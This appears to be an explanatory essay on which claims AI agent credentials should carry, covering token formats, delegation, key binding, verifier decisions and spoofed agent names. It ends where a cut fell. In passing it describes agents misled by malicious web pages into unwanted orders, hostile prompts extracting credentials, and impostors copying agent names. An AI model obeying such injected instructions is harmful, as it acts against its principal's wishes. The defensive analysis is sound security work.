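# What claims AI agent credentials should carry

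## What an agent credential is and what its signature proves

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that carries out tasks by calling tools and online services. When an agent calls someone else's service, the service must accept or refuse the request. An agent credential is a signed set of statements, sent with the call, about who built the agent, which model it runs, on whose authority it acts, and what it may do. Each statement is called a claim and pairs a name with a value. Ordinary software has used signed credentials of this kind for years, and proposals for agents mostly build on them. However, there is no agreed list of the claims an agent credential should carry, and the service that receives the claims often cannot check them.

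Suppose Dana, an office manager, asks a software assistant to reorder printer paper. The assistant, an agent, sends an online shop's server a request to order ten boxes on the office's account.

The quickest way to make this work is to give the agent an API key, a fixed string that the shop issued to the office for automated access. The server looks up the string, finds the office's account and creates the order. This check establishes only that the sender has the key. The request would look the same whether it came from Dana's agent, another agent in the accounts department, a forgotten script or a thief who found the key in a log file.

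In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treat this as an old mistake that agents have revived. Static API keys "do not prove identity", they write, because any person or program with access to a key can use it. Keys also tend to give access to everything behind them, and people leave them in configuration files and logs. Similarly, when someone gives an agent their own password, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the human, and nobody can establish afterwards which of them placed an order. Fisher and Galluzzo call the result an accountability gap. It matters most for payments and health records, where a party must not be able to deny later what it did. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, South (2025) likewise found that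 services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

There is also an organisational reason why the habit persists. Platforms now host many agents for each customer and, as Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, observes, the person who creates an agent is typically not the person entitled to set up access at the services it will call. So nobody issues a credential for each agent, all of a customer's agents end up with the same one, and the service loses track of which agent did what. (Carleton works at Anthropic but published this exploratory draft, in August 2026, as an individual.)

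### Inside a signed token

A signed credential can replace the key. The issuer (here, the platform the assistant runs on) writes and signs the claims. The holder (the agent) keeps the credential and presents it to the verifier (the shop's server), which decides what to allow.

Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out a widely used format for such credentials, now a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. A signed token is one string of characters in three parts, with a full stop between them: a header that identifies the signing algorithm, then the claims, then the signature. The encoding makes the string safe to send in a web request but hides nothing, so anyone who has the token can read it. Once decoded, the claims in the agent's token might look like this:

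```json
{
  "iss": "auth.platform.example",
  "sub": "dana@office.example",
  "aud": "orders.shop.example",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796126700,
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-58c1" },
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                    "x": "mB3x...", "y": "Tq9e..." } }
}
```

The first claim, `iss`, identifies the issuer. The shop's server uses it to find the public key for checking the signature, which works only if the shop has already chosen to accept tokens from this platform. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, the party that the claims describe. Its value must be unique at least among the names the issuer assigns.

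`aud`, the audience, is the intended recipient. Here it is `orders.shop.example`, so a bank that received this token would have to reject it. `exp` is the expiry time and `iat` the time of issue, both in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts five minutes, from noon to 12:05 UTC on 1 December 2026.

`scope` is a space-separated list of permissions. It comes from OAuth, the standard framework for letting one application use a person's account at another without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, makes clear that each service defines what its own scope strings mean, so `orders.create` permits whatever the shop's documentation says it permits, and the string itself does not limit the order to ten boxes.

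The same standard supplies `act`, the actor, which is the party now acting for the subject. With `act` in the token, the shop can tell that the order rests on Dana's authority and that an agent placed it. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. Without `act` the token would identify Dana alone, and as far as the shop could tell it would be dealing with Dana in person, which they call impersonation. So a perfectly well-signed token can reproduce the fault of the shared password. (`act` claims can also nest inside one another, to record a longer chain of delegation.)

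Designers disagree on which claim should name the agent. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. Carleton's draft puts the agent in `sub` because it covers only agents that act on their own behalf. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (April 2026) complains that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent the actor across token types. A verifier that relies on `sub` without knowing the issuer's convention may mistake an agent for its user. All three texts are drafts, though the IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the one by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

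### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

The last claim in the example, `cnf` (for confirmation), contains a public key. Without this claim, the credential would be a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy, just as the API key does. It would still be safer than the API key, because a thief could use it at only one shop and for at most five minutes.

*Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* (Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2016) describes how the `cnf` claim can stop a thief from using a stolen token. The agent generates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public key to the issuer. The issuer puts the public key in the token's `cnf` claim and signs the token. When the agent presents the token, the shop's server can reply with a fresh random value. The agent signs that value with its private key, and the server checks the signature against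 the public key in `cnf`. A thief who copied the token from a log fails this check because they don't have the private key.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a September 2023 standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, turned the idea into a header for ordinary web requests. NIST recommends it as a defence against token theft. For each request, the agent signs a new proof covering the request's method and web address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint computed from it). The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which in Dana's case contains the number of boxes and the delivery address. Only the encrypted connection protects those from alteration on the way.

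Key binding also depends on the verifier checking it. Under the general rule for JSON Web Tokens, a server ignores any claim it does not understand, including `cnf`, unless the application requires otherwise. A shop whose software predates `cnf` might therefore accept a key-bound token as a bearer token without either side noticing.

Possession of the key also does not show that the agent is behaving as it should. Fett and colleagues concede that hostile code running inside a legitimate browser application can produce valid proofs, and warn that a valid proof is not enough on its own for an access decision. An agent that has read a malicious web page and followed its instructions is in a similar position. The key, the token and the proof are all genuine, but Dana did not want the order. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model any access to the agent's credentials, so that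 a hostile prompt cannot extract them. That is sensible, but the surrounding software can still use the credentials to act on a misled model's output.

### The parties behind one agent

Six parties may be involved when `agent-58c1` acts. A model developer trained the model. An agent software developer, possibly a different company, wrote the program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its choices. A platform hosts that program and, in this example, signs the token. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and can stop it, here Dana's employer. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Here that is Dana, or arguably the employer, since the order goes on the company's account. The running instance is the copy of the program that Dana started a few minutes before noon and that will end when the order is done.

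One company may fill several of these roles. For example, a large AI laboratory that sells its own assistant may be the model developer, software developer and platform. The distinction between the roles matters when something goes wrong. If the agent orders a thousand boxes, the fault may lie in the model, in the program around it or in Dana's instructions, and the shop first needs somebody who can stop the agent. The token above identifies the platform, Dana and the agent, but contains nothing about the model, the software developer or the operator.

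It may not identify the running instance either. In Carleton's design, an agent can keep one identifier for weeks or months, however much work it does. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that many agents are short-lived and argue that their credentials should be too. A shop that wants to trace a bad order to one session would need short-lived credentials or an extra claim that identifies the session.

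The issuer knows some of these parties better than others. The platform knows first-hand which program it started. It probably knows the operator from a contract and a billing address. It may know the model only as a name in the program's settings, because the model is often a separate system, run by another company, that the agent calls over the network.

### What a valid signature proves

The issuer signs a token by running a calculation on the header and claims with its private key. The verifier runs a matching calculation with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character since signing. A valid signature therefore proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true.

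Suppose the platform adds a `model` claim with the value `M-4`, but the agent runs the cheaper `M-3`. The signature is still valid, because it is calculated only from the characters of the claim. The format was not meant to check whether claims are true. Jones and colleagues define a claim as "a piece of information asserted about a subject", and their sample token has an issuer called `joe` and a claim, `is_root`, with the value `true`. The token passes its check whether or not anybody has root access (unrestricted control of a computer).

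A signature ties the claims to a key, but the verifier needs grounds outside the token for believing that the key belongs to the named issuer. The sample token is even weaker proof of who issued it. Instead of a signature, it has a code computed with a secret that the issuer and verifier share, so either of them could have produced the code.

An issuer makes some claims true by signing them. The expiry time is whatever the issuer sets, and a permission is valid if the issuer has the authority to grant it. Claims about the model, the operator or a test result report facts that exist independently of the token, so the issuer can be mistaken or lie about them.

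The amount of evidence behind such a report varies widely. Kasselman and colleagues let issuers decide whether to sign based on anything from hardware evidence to the operator's own assertions, and they prescribe no particular method. Two tokens could therefore carry the same claim under equally valid signatures, even if one relies on a measurement and the other only on an assertion.

Adding another signature does not by itself make the claims about an agent more reliable. In Carleton's design, the platform's token goes first to an authorization server, usually one that the shop's own vendor runs. That server checks the token and issues a second one for the order system. The order system now has a signature from a server it trusts, but the claims about the agent still rest only on the platform's assertion unless the authorization server has checked those too.

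The signature does give the shop somebody to hold responsible. If the agent turns out to have been running `M-3`, the platform cannot easily deny having signed the claim that it was running `M-4`. That may be worth a lot if the platform has a reputation or a contract to lose, but very little if the issuer is an unknown company.

Verifiers know what to do with `aud` and `exp`. The dispute is over claims about the agent itself and the parties behind it. Kasselman and colleagues allow a credential to carry additional attributes and mention a few examples, without settling on a list. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft from February, asked the public what metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and whether it should stay fixed or change with the task. Their project starts with agents inside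 an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, which is what Dana's agent is from the shop's point of view. Meanwhile, South warns, vendors could each build an identity system of their own. Seven kinds of claim are in dispute:

- A developer claim identifies the organisation that trained the model or the one that wrote the agent software, and it needs to make clear which.
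- The model claim gives the name and version of the model that the agent runs.
- An operator claim identifies the organisation that runs the agent and can stop it.
- The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts.
- Claims about permitted actions set out what the agent may do for that principal, and within what limits.
- Certifications are reports that the agent, its model or its operator has passed some test or audit.
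- A jurisdiction claim indicates which country's or state's law applies to the agent and to those responsible for it.

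## Starting from the decision the verifier has to make

Which of these seven claims a credential needs depends on what the recipient will do with them. Dana's shop has to decide whether to ship ten boxes of paper. A bank that receives a payment instruction from the same agent could lose more, and may have to prove months later that the account holder approved the payment. A credential that suits one could easily contain too little or too much for the other.

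An agent's request may arrive without any credential. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, points out that many agents will work through the customer's own browser or phone, where the service sees only an ordinary logged-in customer. A service therefore needs some protection that works without a credential, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

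When an agent does present evidence, Loosemore recommends three checks: who operates the agent, whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits. The last check requires nothing from the agent, and it still works if somebody has hijacked the agent to take harmful actions that the permission covers.

The table below applies this way of thinking to six verifiers.

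| Verifier | Question it must answer | Claims that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's internal API | Is this one of our agents, and is this part of its job? | Agent identifier; its team or role; the employee it acts for, if any |
| A shop | Did the customer allow this purchase, and who will pay? | Customer account; what the agent may buy, up to what amount and until when |
| A bank | Did the account holder approve this payment, and can we prove it later? | Verified identity of the account holder; approved payee and amount; operator |
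| A website managing automated traffic | Should we admit this agent, slow it down or block it? | A stable identifier for the agent or its operator; sometimes proof that a real person is behind it |
| Another agent | Is it safe to hand over this task or this data? | Operator; authority to make commitments; available tools; treatment of confidential data |
| An investigator after an incident | Which agent did this, on whose instructions, and who can stop it? | Instance, operator and principal; delegation chain; model and version |

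The website needs the least information. *AgentID Protocol* (2026), a draft from March, mentions the threats of spam, fake appointments, scraping, and agents that falsely claim to represent a reputable organisation. To stop the first three, a site mostly needs to recognise a returning agent or operator, which doesn't require anyone's name.

The investigator needs the most information, but doesn't need it at the moment of the request. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the person behind an agent and reveal it when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The shop would then only have to store an identifier that links to the intermediary's records, provided those records are kept after the agent no longer exists.

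Proposals so far reflect four views of how much a credential should carry. Each is at its most convincing with particular verifiers in mind.

### An identifier, a key and an expiry

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that calls other programs. Their draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, an address-like string that is unique within its trust domain (roughly, the systems under one authority). The credential must tie a cryptographic key to this identifier and include an expiry time. All other attributes are optional.

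The best argument for this minimal view is that the system with access to the evidence does the checking. Before issuing a credential, that system assesses the agent and its surroundings, and a risky deployment may require several independent kinds of evidence. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier and attributes it contains, and how long it lasts. A service that later reads the model's version in the credential can't repeat any of this assessment, but a short credential lifetime makes the issuer repeat it regularly.

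Some facts change too quickly to put in a credential. Kasselman and colleagues let services subscribe to notices of security events, such as a session ending or an agent's risk level rising. They also ask deployments to disclose as little personal or sensitive information in tokens as possible. Where limiting disclosure matters most, they prefer an opaque token, which contains no readable claims, so the service has to ask the authorization server about it.

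Carleton works out a version of the same idea. The sample token describes a "Support Triage Agent" with an opaque identifier, a display name, a namespace, a group, a role and the channel where the agent works. The token has no model claim. Each service keeps its own table that maps such properties to permissions, and a role grants nothing by itself. A customer's administrator approves the platform's issuer once, and the authorization server then accepts each new agent the first time it appears.

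There is also a practical argument. Jeff Lombardo, one of Kasselman's co-authors, recalls that identity specialists had already spent most of two decades building tools for authentication, authorisation, delegation and monitoring. The lesson he draws in *Assembly Required* is that the job is to combine those tools.

However, the minimum applies to the agent's identity credential, which the agent uses to obtain an access token. Kasselman and colleagues expect the access token to identify the user and typically to carry further claims about context, attestation or policy. Under their proposal, a shop would therefore base its decision on more than an identifier.

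### A full description of the agent

On the descriptive view, a service should learn what kind of agent it is dealing with. The fullest list of claims comes from Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, an individual's proposal to extend OpenID Connect, the widely used standard for logging in to one site through an account at another. It has thirteen claims:

| Claim | Content | Status |
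|---|---|---|
| `agent_type` | Kind of agent, such as assistant, retrieval or coding | Required |
| `agent_model` | Model that the agent runs | Required |
| `agent_version` | Version of that model | Recommended |
| `agent_provider` | Organisation that provides or hosts the agent | Required |
| `agent_instance_id` | Identifier of the running instance | Required |
| `delegator_sub` | Party that most recently passed authority to the agent | Required |
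| `delegation_chain` | Steps by which authority reached the agent, in order | Optional |
| `delegation_purpose` | Reason for the delegation | Recommended |
| `delegation_constraints` | Limits that the delegator placed on the agent | Optional |
| `agent_capabilities` | List of things the agent can do | Recommended |
| `agent_trust_level` | Trust classification of the agent | Optional |
| `agent_attestation` | Attestation evidence, or a reference to it | Recommended |
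| `agent_context_id` | Identifier of the conversation or task | Recommended |

*OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a similar profile, with claims for ownership, trust posture, permissions and compliance screening.

A service would want these claims because two agents with the same permission can use it very differently, and what an agent can do may change when its model does. Standard claims also let a service write one rule for a whole class of agents, including agents it has not encountered before. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) gives a worked example in which an agent called RiskAnalyzerBot asks a company database for quarterly sales summaries. The sample policy grants access only if the agent has credentials for a financial analyst's role, for sales analytics and for compliance with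 SOX, the US law on financial reporting. The agent's declared tools must also include a database connector that covers the sales tables.

This is good evidence that some descriptive claims can affect a decision. But the identity that Huang and colleagues propose contains much more than the policy uses. It has room for a hash of the model's parameters, the training data and methods, software dependencies, the agent's main reasoning methods and its known failure modes. None of these appears in the sample policy. (Provider and software version do play a part at an earlier stage, when another agent searches for a suitable analyst.)

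The required claims in Nagabhushanaradhya's list also have problems. An agent that acts on its own account, like those in Carleton's draft, has no delegator to put in `delegator_sub`. The `agent_type` claim holds only one value, but the suggested values include both `coding` and `supervised`, and a coding agent may well be supervised. Under the proposal, implementers should include only the information necessary for authorisation decisions, yet the five required claims would hardly all be necessary for an employer's payroll system that already has a record of its own agents.

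### The person behind the agent

Unlike software, a person or company can pay a debt or answer a complaint, and remains answerable when the agent changes its model or shuts down. This is the strongest reason to put the principal first, and it doesn't depend on any particular technology. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that people will deal more readily with an agent if they can seek redress from a legal entity behind it.

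Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, illustrated the problem in a November webinar with a hypothetical traveller called Sarah. She gives her household's AI assistant the login for her frequent flyer account so that it can watch fares. One night it redeems 120,000 miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked about a flight or somebody hijacked the account. As Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports, the company's speakers objected that giving each agent its own key would let the airline identify the agent but not the person who gave the order. Showing the same key everywhere would also let websites track Sarah's travels. The speakers proposed instead that a government, bank or airline issue Sarah a credential, which she would use to authorise her agent.

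According to the same report, the World Bank has recommended that every grant of authority record seven things: the principal, the party making the grant, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the current status, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. The list includes nothing about the agent's model.

Proof, another identity company, launched a protocol called x401 in June 2026 that combines proof of identity with proof of authority. Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes Proof's chief executive as saying that trust "will come from knowing who stands behind" the actions and content that AI produces. In version 0.2.0, the current draft of Buchner and Agarwal's *x401*, the service requests the proof it needs and chooses which issuers it trusts. It might ask for proof that a real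 person is involved, proof of country of residence, or proof of an organisation's standing. An identifier for the agent itself is optional.

Indicio and Proof both sell the kind of credential they say is missing, and Sarah's case supports their argument less clearly than it first seems to. If her husband had typed his request into a household assistant that Sarah had authorised, the airline might have received good proof of Sarah's identity. A limit on what the assistant could do would have helped more, because she had given it access only to watch fares. Airlines also disagree about how much they need to know. United said in November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, whereas Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. An airline that can enforce such terms has less need to know who gave the order.

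### Evidence of safe behaviour

An agent with a known principal and valid permission can still do harm if it misunderstands its instructions or follows somebody else's. A refund doesn't undo every harm. If two companies' agents negotiate and one discloses a trade secret, the company that owned the secret can't get it back. Before the negotiation, that company would want some assurance that the other agent deletes confidential information after use.

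Chan and colleagues include this in a list of claims a certificate might contain. The others are the tools an agent can use, its capabilities after any modifications, and how much autonomy it is allowed. They mention, for instance, that users might want to avoid agents more capable than their own, in case stronger agents are better at manipulating weaker ones. They also hope that developers would compete to build agents with good certificates if customers could choose them.

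The assurance view is the hardest to support with the available evidence. Chan and colleagues accept that a certificate should contain only what current science can establish about an agent, and that it may be difficult to usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. Sometimes it is easier to check the agent's work. A company that receives code from an agent, for example, can test the code even if it doesn't know how reliable the agent generally is.

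Replies to NIST's question about essential metadata don't fit neatly into one camp. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the digital identity software company SpruceID, combines the descriptive and principal-first views. It requests the owning organisation, the hardware and software context, the agent's capabilities (again meaning permissions) and a delegation chain that ends with a responsible legal person. SpruceID is also worried about safety, because generative AI solves problems in ways that are hard to predict, but it proposes narrow permissions and continuous monitoring rather than a safety certificate.

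### Where the four views really disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if one applies each proposal to a different verifier. An airline that received Carleton's sample token would learn that the agent belongs to the group `support-eng`, which means something only to people who know how the customer is organised. Sarah's passport credential would add nothing at an internal API whose owner already has her in the staff directory.

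Yaron Sheffer noted this in a June 2026 review of the minimal draft, which Bu (2026) quotes in full in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. Sheffer supported the work but found that the workload model suits companies that build, run and attest their own agents. It is "much less of a fit" for companies that buy or rent agents, since they may not be able to attest those agents or control their identities. Sheffer also suggested tiers, with identity alone for calls within one domain that involve no delegation, and OAuth added only when the service needs to know about delegated authority.

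A month later the working group discussed whether to adopt the draft. Several participants were very supportive, according to the IETF's *WIMSE IETF 126 Meeting Notes* (2026). One objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The working group later adopted the draft, so the work will continue there, but adoption doesn't make the model fit a stranger's agent.

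Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the same verifier in mind. For example, a bank might receive a payment instruction from an agent it has never seen, on a platform it barely knows.

The bank first has to decide how far to rely on someone else's checks. Kasselman and colleagues don't prescribe which checks an issuer performs. That does little harm inside one company, because the employer can find out which were done. Since the bank can't, an identifier and an expiry give it little basis for its decision. A longer description doesn't help if it comes from the same platform, which the bank barely knows.

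It is also unclear whether proof of the principal's authority is enough. The argument for the principal-first view is that the account holder approved this payee and this amount, so the bank may pay. The argument for also requiring evidence of safe behaviour is that a misled agent might have presented the payment to the account holder under false pretences. Both arguments have merit. How often approvals go wrong in this way, and whether any certificate would predict it, are empirical questions.

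The last dispute is over when the agent should send its claims. Nagabhushanaradhya would put a standard description into the agent's token before anyone asks for it. Buchner and Agarwal have the service ask first. So does *AAuth-Headers* (2026), an April draft in which a server can require a signed request that proves possession of a key, a verified agent identity, some action by the user, or an approval. Asking first requires an extra exchange of messages. Sending everything in advance is quicker and gives an investigator more information later, but it discloses claims that most recipients will never use. For routine calls between parties that know each other's rules, the agent could send what the service always asks for without waiting for the request.

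### A test for including a claim

Even true claims can create privacy and security risks. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that identity claims can let different services track the same agent, and that delegation chains can expose how an organisation works. Chan and colleagues add that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers pick valuable targets and find websites where they could plant malicious instructions. So it is reasonable to leave a claim out unless somebody can show what it would be used for.

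A small calculation shows what they would have to establish. Suppose the shop earns $10 on Dana's order, but would lose $50 if it turned out that nobody had authorised it. If *p* is the probability that the order is unauthorised, the shop's expected gain from accepting, in dollars, is

10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p*

The expected gain is positive when *p* is below one in six. If about 2% of similar orders are unauthorised, the shop should accept the order, with an expected gain of $8.80.

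Suppose the token has one more claim, and that even its most worrying value would raise *p* only from 2% to 3%. The shop would still accept, so reading the claim would not affect its decision.

A claim with a more alarming value could raise *p* above one in six, but only if the shop has reason to believe it. If fraudsters can get a token that calls their agent highly trusted just as easily as honest customers can, *p* stays at 2%.

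Finally, the estimate should already include whatever the shop can learn more simply from Dana's order history, the card company or a message to Dana. A claim that only repeats this information can't change the estimate.

This gives a test with three parts, all of which a claim has to pass:

1. At least one value that the claim could take would change the verifier's decision.
2. The verifier has grounds to believe the claim.
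3. No simpler source would give the verifier the same information.

Besides accepting or refusing a request, a service may ask for confirmation, lower a limit or hold an order for review. An investigator decides later, and a claim can pass the first part because it would change whom the investigator contacts. It may still fail the third if the platform keeps reliable records and the credential contains an identifier that leads to them.

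A claim could allow Dana's agent to buy up to ten boxes of paper for no more than $400. The `orders.create` scope in the earlier token sets no such limit. With the new claim, the shop would reject an order for a thousand boxes, so the claim passes the first part.

It can also pass the second. Dana decides the limit, so nobody has to measure anything about the agent. The shop only needs to know that she set it. Kasselman and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the user logs in at the authorization server and explicitly approves the access before the server issues a token. If the shop runs that server, it receives Dana's approval directly.

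The claim belongs in the credential because the simpler sources are inadequate. The shop's own cap on orders reflects what the shop will tolerate, not what Dana wants. The shop could ask her about every order, but then she would be doing much of the work she gave to the agent.

In Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal, an `agent_type` claim with the value `supervised` means that the agent requires human supervision for key actions. This claim looks just as relevant, because the shop might well skip its usual confirmation message if a person is already watching. It therefore passes the first part of the test.

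But the shop has little reason to believe it. The shop can't see whether anybody looked at this order, or whether an order for paper counts as a key action. The platform has an interest in orders going through smoothly. Chan and colleagues also caution that agents under regular human oversight are not necessarily more trustworthy.

The shop can also find out more simply by sending Dana a message. Similarly, Kasselman and colleagues don't accept an approval that a person gives inside the agent's interface as sufficient authorisation until the authorization server has confirmed it. For the shop, then, `supervised` fails two parts of the test and should be left out of the credential.

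Inside Dana's company, the internal API would have grounds to believe a claim that the agent is supervised, because the employer runs the platform and can verify that it stops for human approval. But the employer could also have the API look up the approval for the particular action, which would be more useful than a general claim of supervision.

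## Telling checked claims from self-asserted ones

The `supervised` claim is no use to Dana's shop, mainly because the shop has only the platform's word for it. Self-asserted claims like this look the same in a signed token as checked ones. A self-asserted claim is backed only by the word of the party it describes, while a checked claim has been tested against evidence by someone else, using a method the verifier can learn.

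The same platform can sign both checked and self-asserted claims, so knowing who signed a claim isn't enough to tell which kind it is. If the platform states that it stops every agent for human approval, that claim is self-asserted. If it states that Dana's employer operates the agent, it may have looked the company up in an official register before signing, or it may have copied the name from a sign-up form. A copied claim is still only the employer's word, even though the platform signed it.

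### How much a claim can tell a verifier

Suppose a service receives one request from each of 1,000 agents, 50 of which (5%) are hostile. All 950 honest agents make the same claim, for instance that a registered company operates them. If all 50 hostile agents make it too, 5% of the requests with the claim are hostile, and the service learns nothing from it. If only one in ten hostile agents can make the claim, 955 requests include it, and only 5 of those (about 0.5%) are hostile.

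In general, let *h* be the hostile share of all requests, *t* the fraction of honest agents that state X, and *f* the fraction of hostile agents that state it. Among the requests that state X, the hostile share is

*hf* / (*hf* + (1 − *h*)*t*)

With *h* = 0.05, *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.1, this is 0.005 / 0.955, or 0.52%. If *f* equals *t*, the result is still *h*, however impressive the claim sounds.

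A service that would lose 99 times as much from a hostile request as it earns from an honest one should accept requests only if fewer than 1% are hostile. It would refuse these agents without the claim, when the hostile share is 5%, and accept them with it, when the share is 0.5%.

The absence of a claim can also be informative, but only once most honest agents have the claim. In the example above, every agent that doesn't state X is hostile. But if X were new, perhaps only 20% of honest agents would state it. If 10% of hostile agents could still state it, the hostile share would be 2.6% among requests with the claim and 5.6% among those without. Since 5.6% is barely above the original 5%, the service would have little reason to turn agents away for lacking X.

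A claim is informative only to the extent that it is difficult or expensive to fake, and that burden must be greater for hostile agents than for honest ones. A fee that deterred the same proportion of each would leave the hostile share of agents unchanged.

A hostile agent can also get a claim without lying. A fraudster can register a real company and state X truthfully. An honest agent that has followed instructions on a malicious web page still has all its genuine claims. Both cases raise *f*. It can also rise over time, because attackers have a reason to acquire a claim once it brings some advantage.

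### Claims that anyone could copy

For decades, browsers and bots have identified themselves to websites with a self-asserted claim, a line of text called the user-agent string. Nothing in the string proves that the name is right. In the mid-1990s, some websites sent their more elaborate pages only to Netscape's browser, which identified itself as "Mozilla". Microsoft therefore put "Mozilla" in Internet Explorer's string, and later browsers did the same.

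DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025) describes an earlier "gentleman's agreement" under which well-behaved bots, such as Google's crawler, gave their own names, while bad bots posed as ordinary users. That worked while a bot's name got it little special treatment. Some sites now give well-known AI agents more lenient treatment, so an attacker can gain by using one of their names.

In a test reported in *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent requests to 698,214 reachable websites under the name ChatGPT-User, which belongs to an OpenAI agent. OpenAI publishes the network addresses this agent uses, so the sites could have detected that the requests came from elsewhere. But 79.7% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged the request, and only 17.8% stopped it.

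The results appeared in a joint report with Amazon Web Services, Botify and Retail Economics. PPC Land dates the report to 7 March 2026, but DataDome's *Why 38% of Consumers Now Use AI to Shop Online* (2026) called it newly published on 12 January, so the test probably took place in 2025.

DataDome's test doesn't quite establish its conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an impostor. Many pages are open to everyone, so a site may have sent the page without looking at the name the sender gave, and DataDome reports no comparison with the same request under an unknown name. The false name rarely caused the sender trouble, but it is unclear how often it helped.

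Impostors do use these names. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as Meta's crawler and 7.9 million falsely labeled as ChatGPT-User in traffic from early 2026. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of the requests under that name. A name that anyone can copy may therefore be accurate most of the time, as long as few attackers copy it.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a privacy standard from 2002, shows what can happen when a copied claim brings a clear benefit. It let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. A site could attach a short version to its cookies, with three- and four-letter codes for details such as the kinds of data it collected and how long it kept them. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 blocked third-party cookies that had no codes or had codes for practices Microsoft considered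 unsatisfactory.

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected the codes of 33,139 websites and used scripts to find invalid, missing and contradictory ones. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default settings would have let through 98% of the faulty sets of codes. Amazon's site sent a single made-up code, `AMZN`, and Facebook's had earlier sent `HONK`.

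Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but many sites had evidently copied codes just to get past the filter. One faulty set, which Microsoft had recommended as a workaround on its support website, occurred 2,756 times. Another 4,360 sites used a set published in a blog post with the promise that it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". This set had no formal errors, so the scripts didn't count it. Leon and colleagues looked at 30 of these sites. They could find no readable privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 matched the codes.

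Internet Explorer's check would have accepted 99% of the sites that sent codes, so it could do little to distinguish careful sites from careless ones.

The threat of legal action didn't help either. Cranor (2002) warned that a proposed trick for passing the filter violated the specification, and that many people thought the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably consider it deceptive. Regulators from several countries agreed that year that a P3P policy was legally binding. But according to Leon and colleagues, by 2010 the FTC had not taken action against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

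### Keys, registers and the issuer's records

The simplest remedy for a copied name is to require a signature. In Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the IETF, an agent signs its web requests, and the organisation behind it publishes the matching public keys. Akamai, a content delivery company, explains that sites can look up these keys in a directory at a standard address. DataDome's fake requests would have failed this check, which proves that the sender controls a key published by the owner of a particular domain.

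But an attacker can register a similar-looking domain for a few dollars and publish a valid key there. DataDome also notes that the signature identifies the platform a request came from but not what the agent is trying to do.

An attacker may not need to steal a key. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, an individual's draft from July, that someone with a user's platform password can start a new agent on that account and obtain genuine credentials for their own key. He recommends that platforms log these events as carefully as they log token issuance, and limit how many each account can trigger.

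Looking up a claim in an official register can show that a company exists, where it is incorporated, or whether it has a licence. This is better evidence than the company's own statement if the register is accurate and up to date. But company names and registration numbers are usually public, so a fraudster can copy those of a respectable firm. The lookup must be combined with evidence linking the firm to the agent, such as proof that the firm controls the agent's key or the domain that published it, although this doesn't rule out a fraudster who owns the company.

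For many claims, the best evidence is in the issuer's own records. Kasselman and colleagues list several such signals, including the agent's configuration, where it is running, and where its software came from. These are good evidence of what the platform's systems have recorded, but the records can be out of date or wrong.

Agent identifiers can be misleading in ways that the recipient can't detect. McGuinness gives the example of a platform that assigns one identifier to a pool of agents, so a service can't block one agent without blocking the rest. Reusing an old identifier for a new agent is worse, because an investigator may blame the wrong agent.

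Even accurate records don't predict what the agent will do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that a credential for a running program "authenticates the container and not the content".

### Hardware and independent attesters

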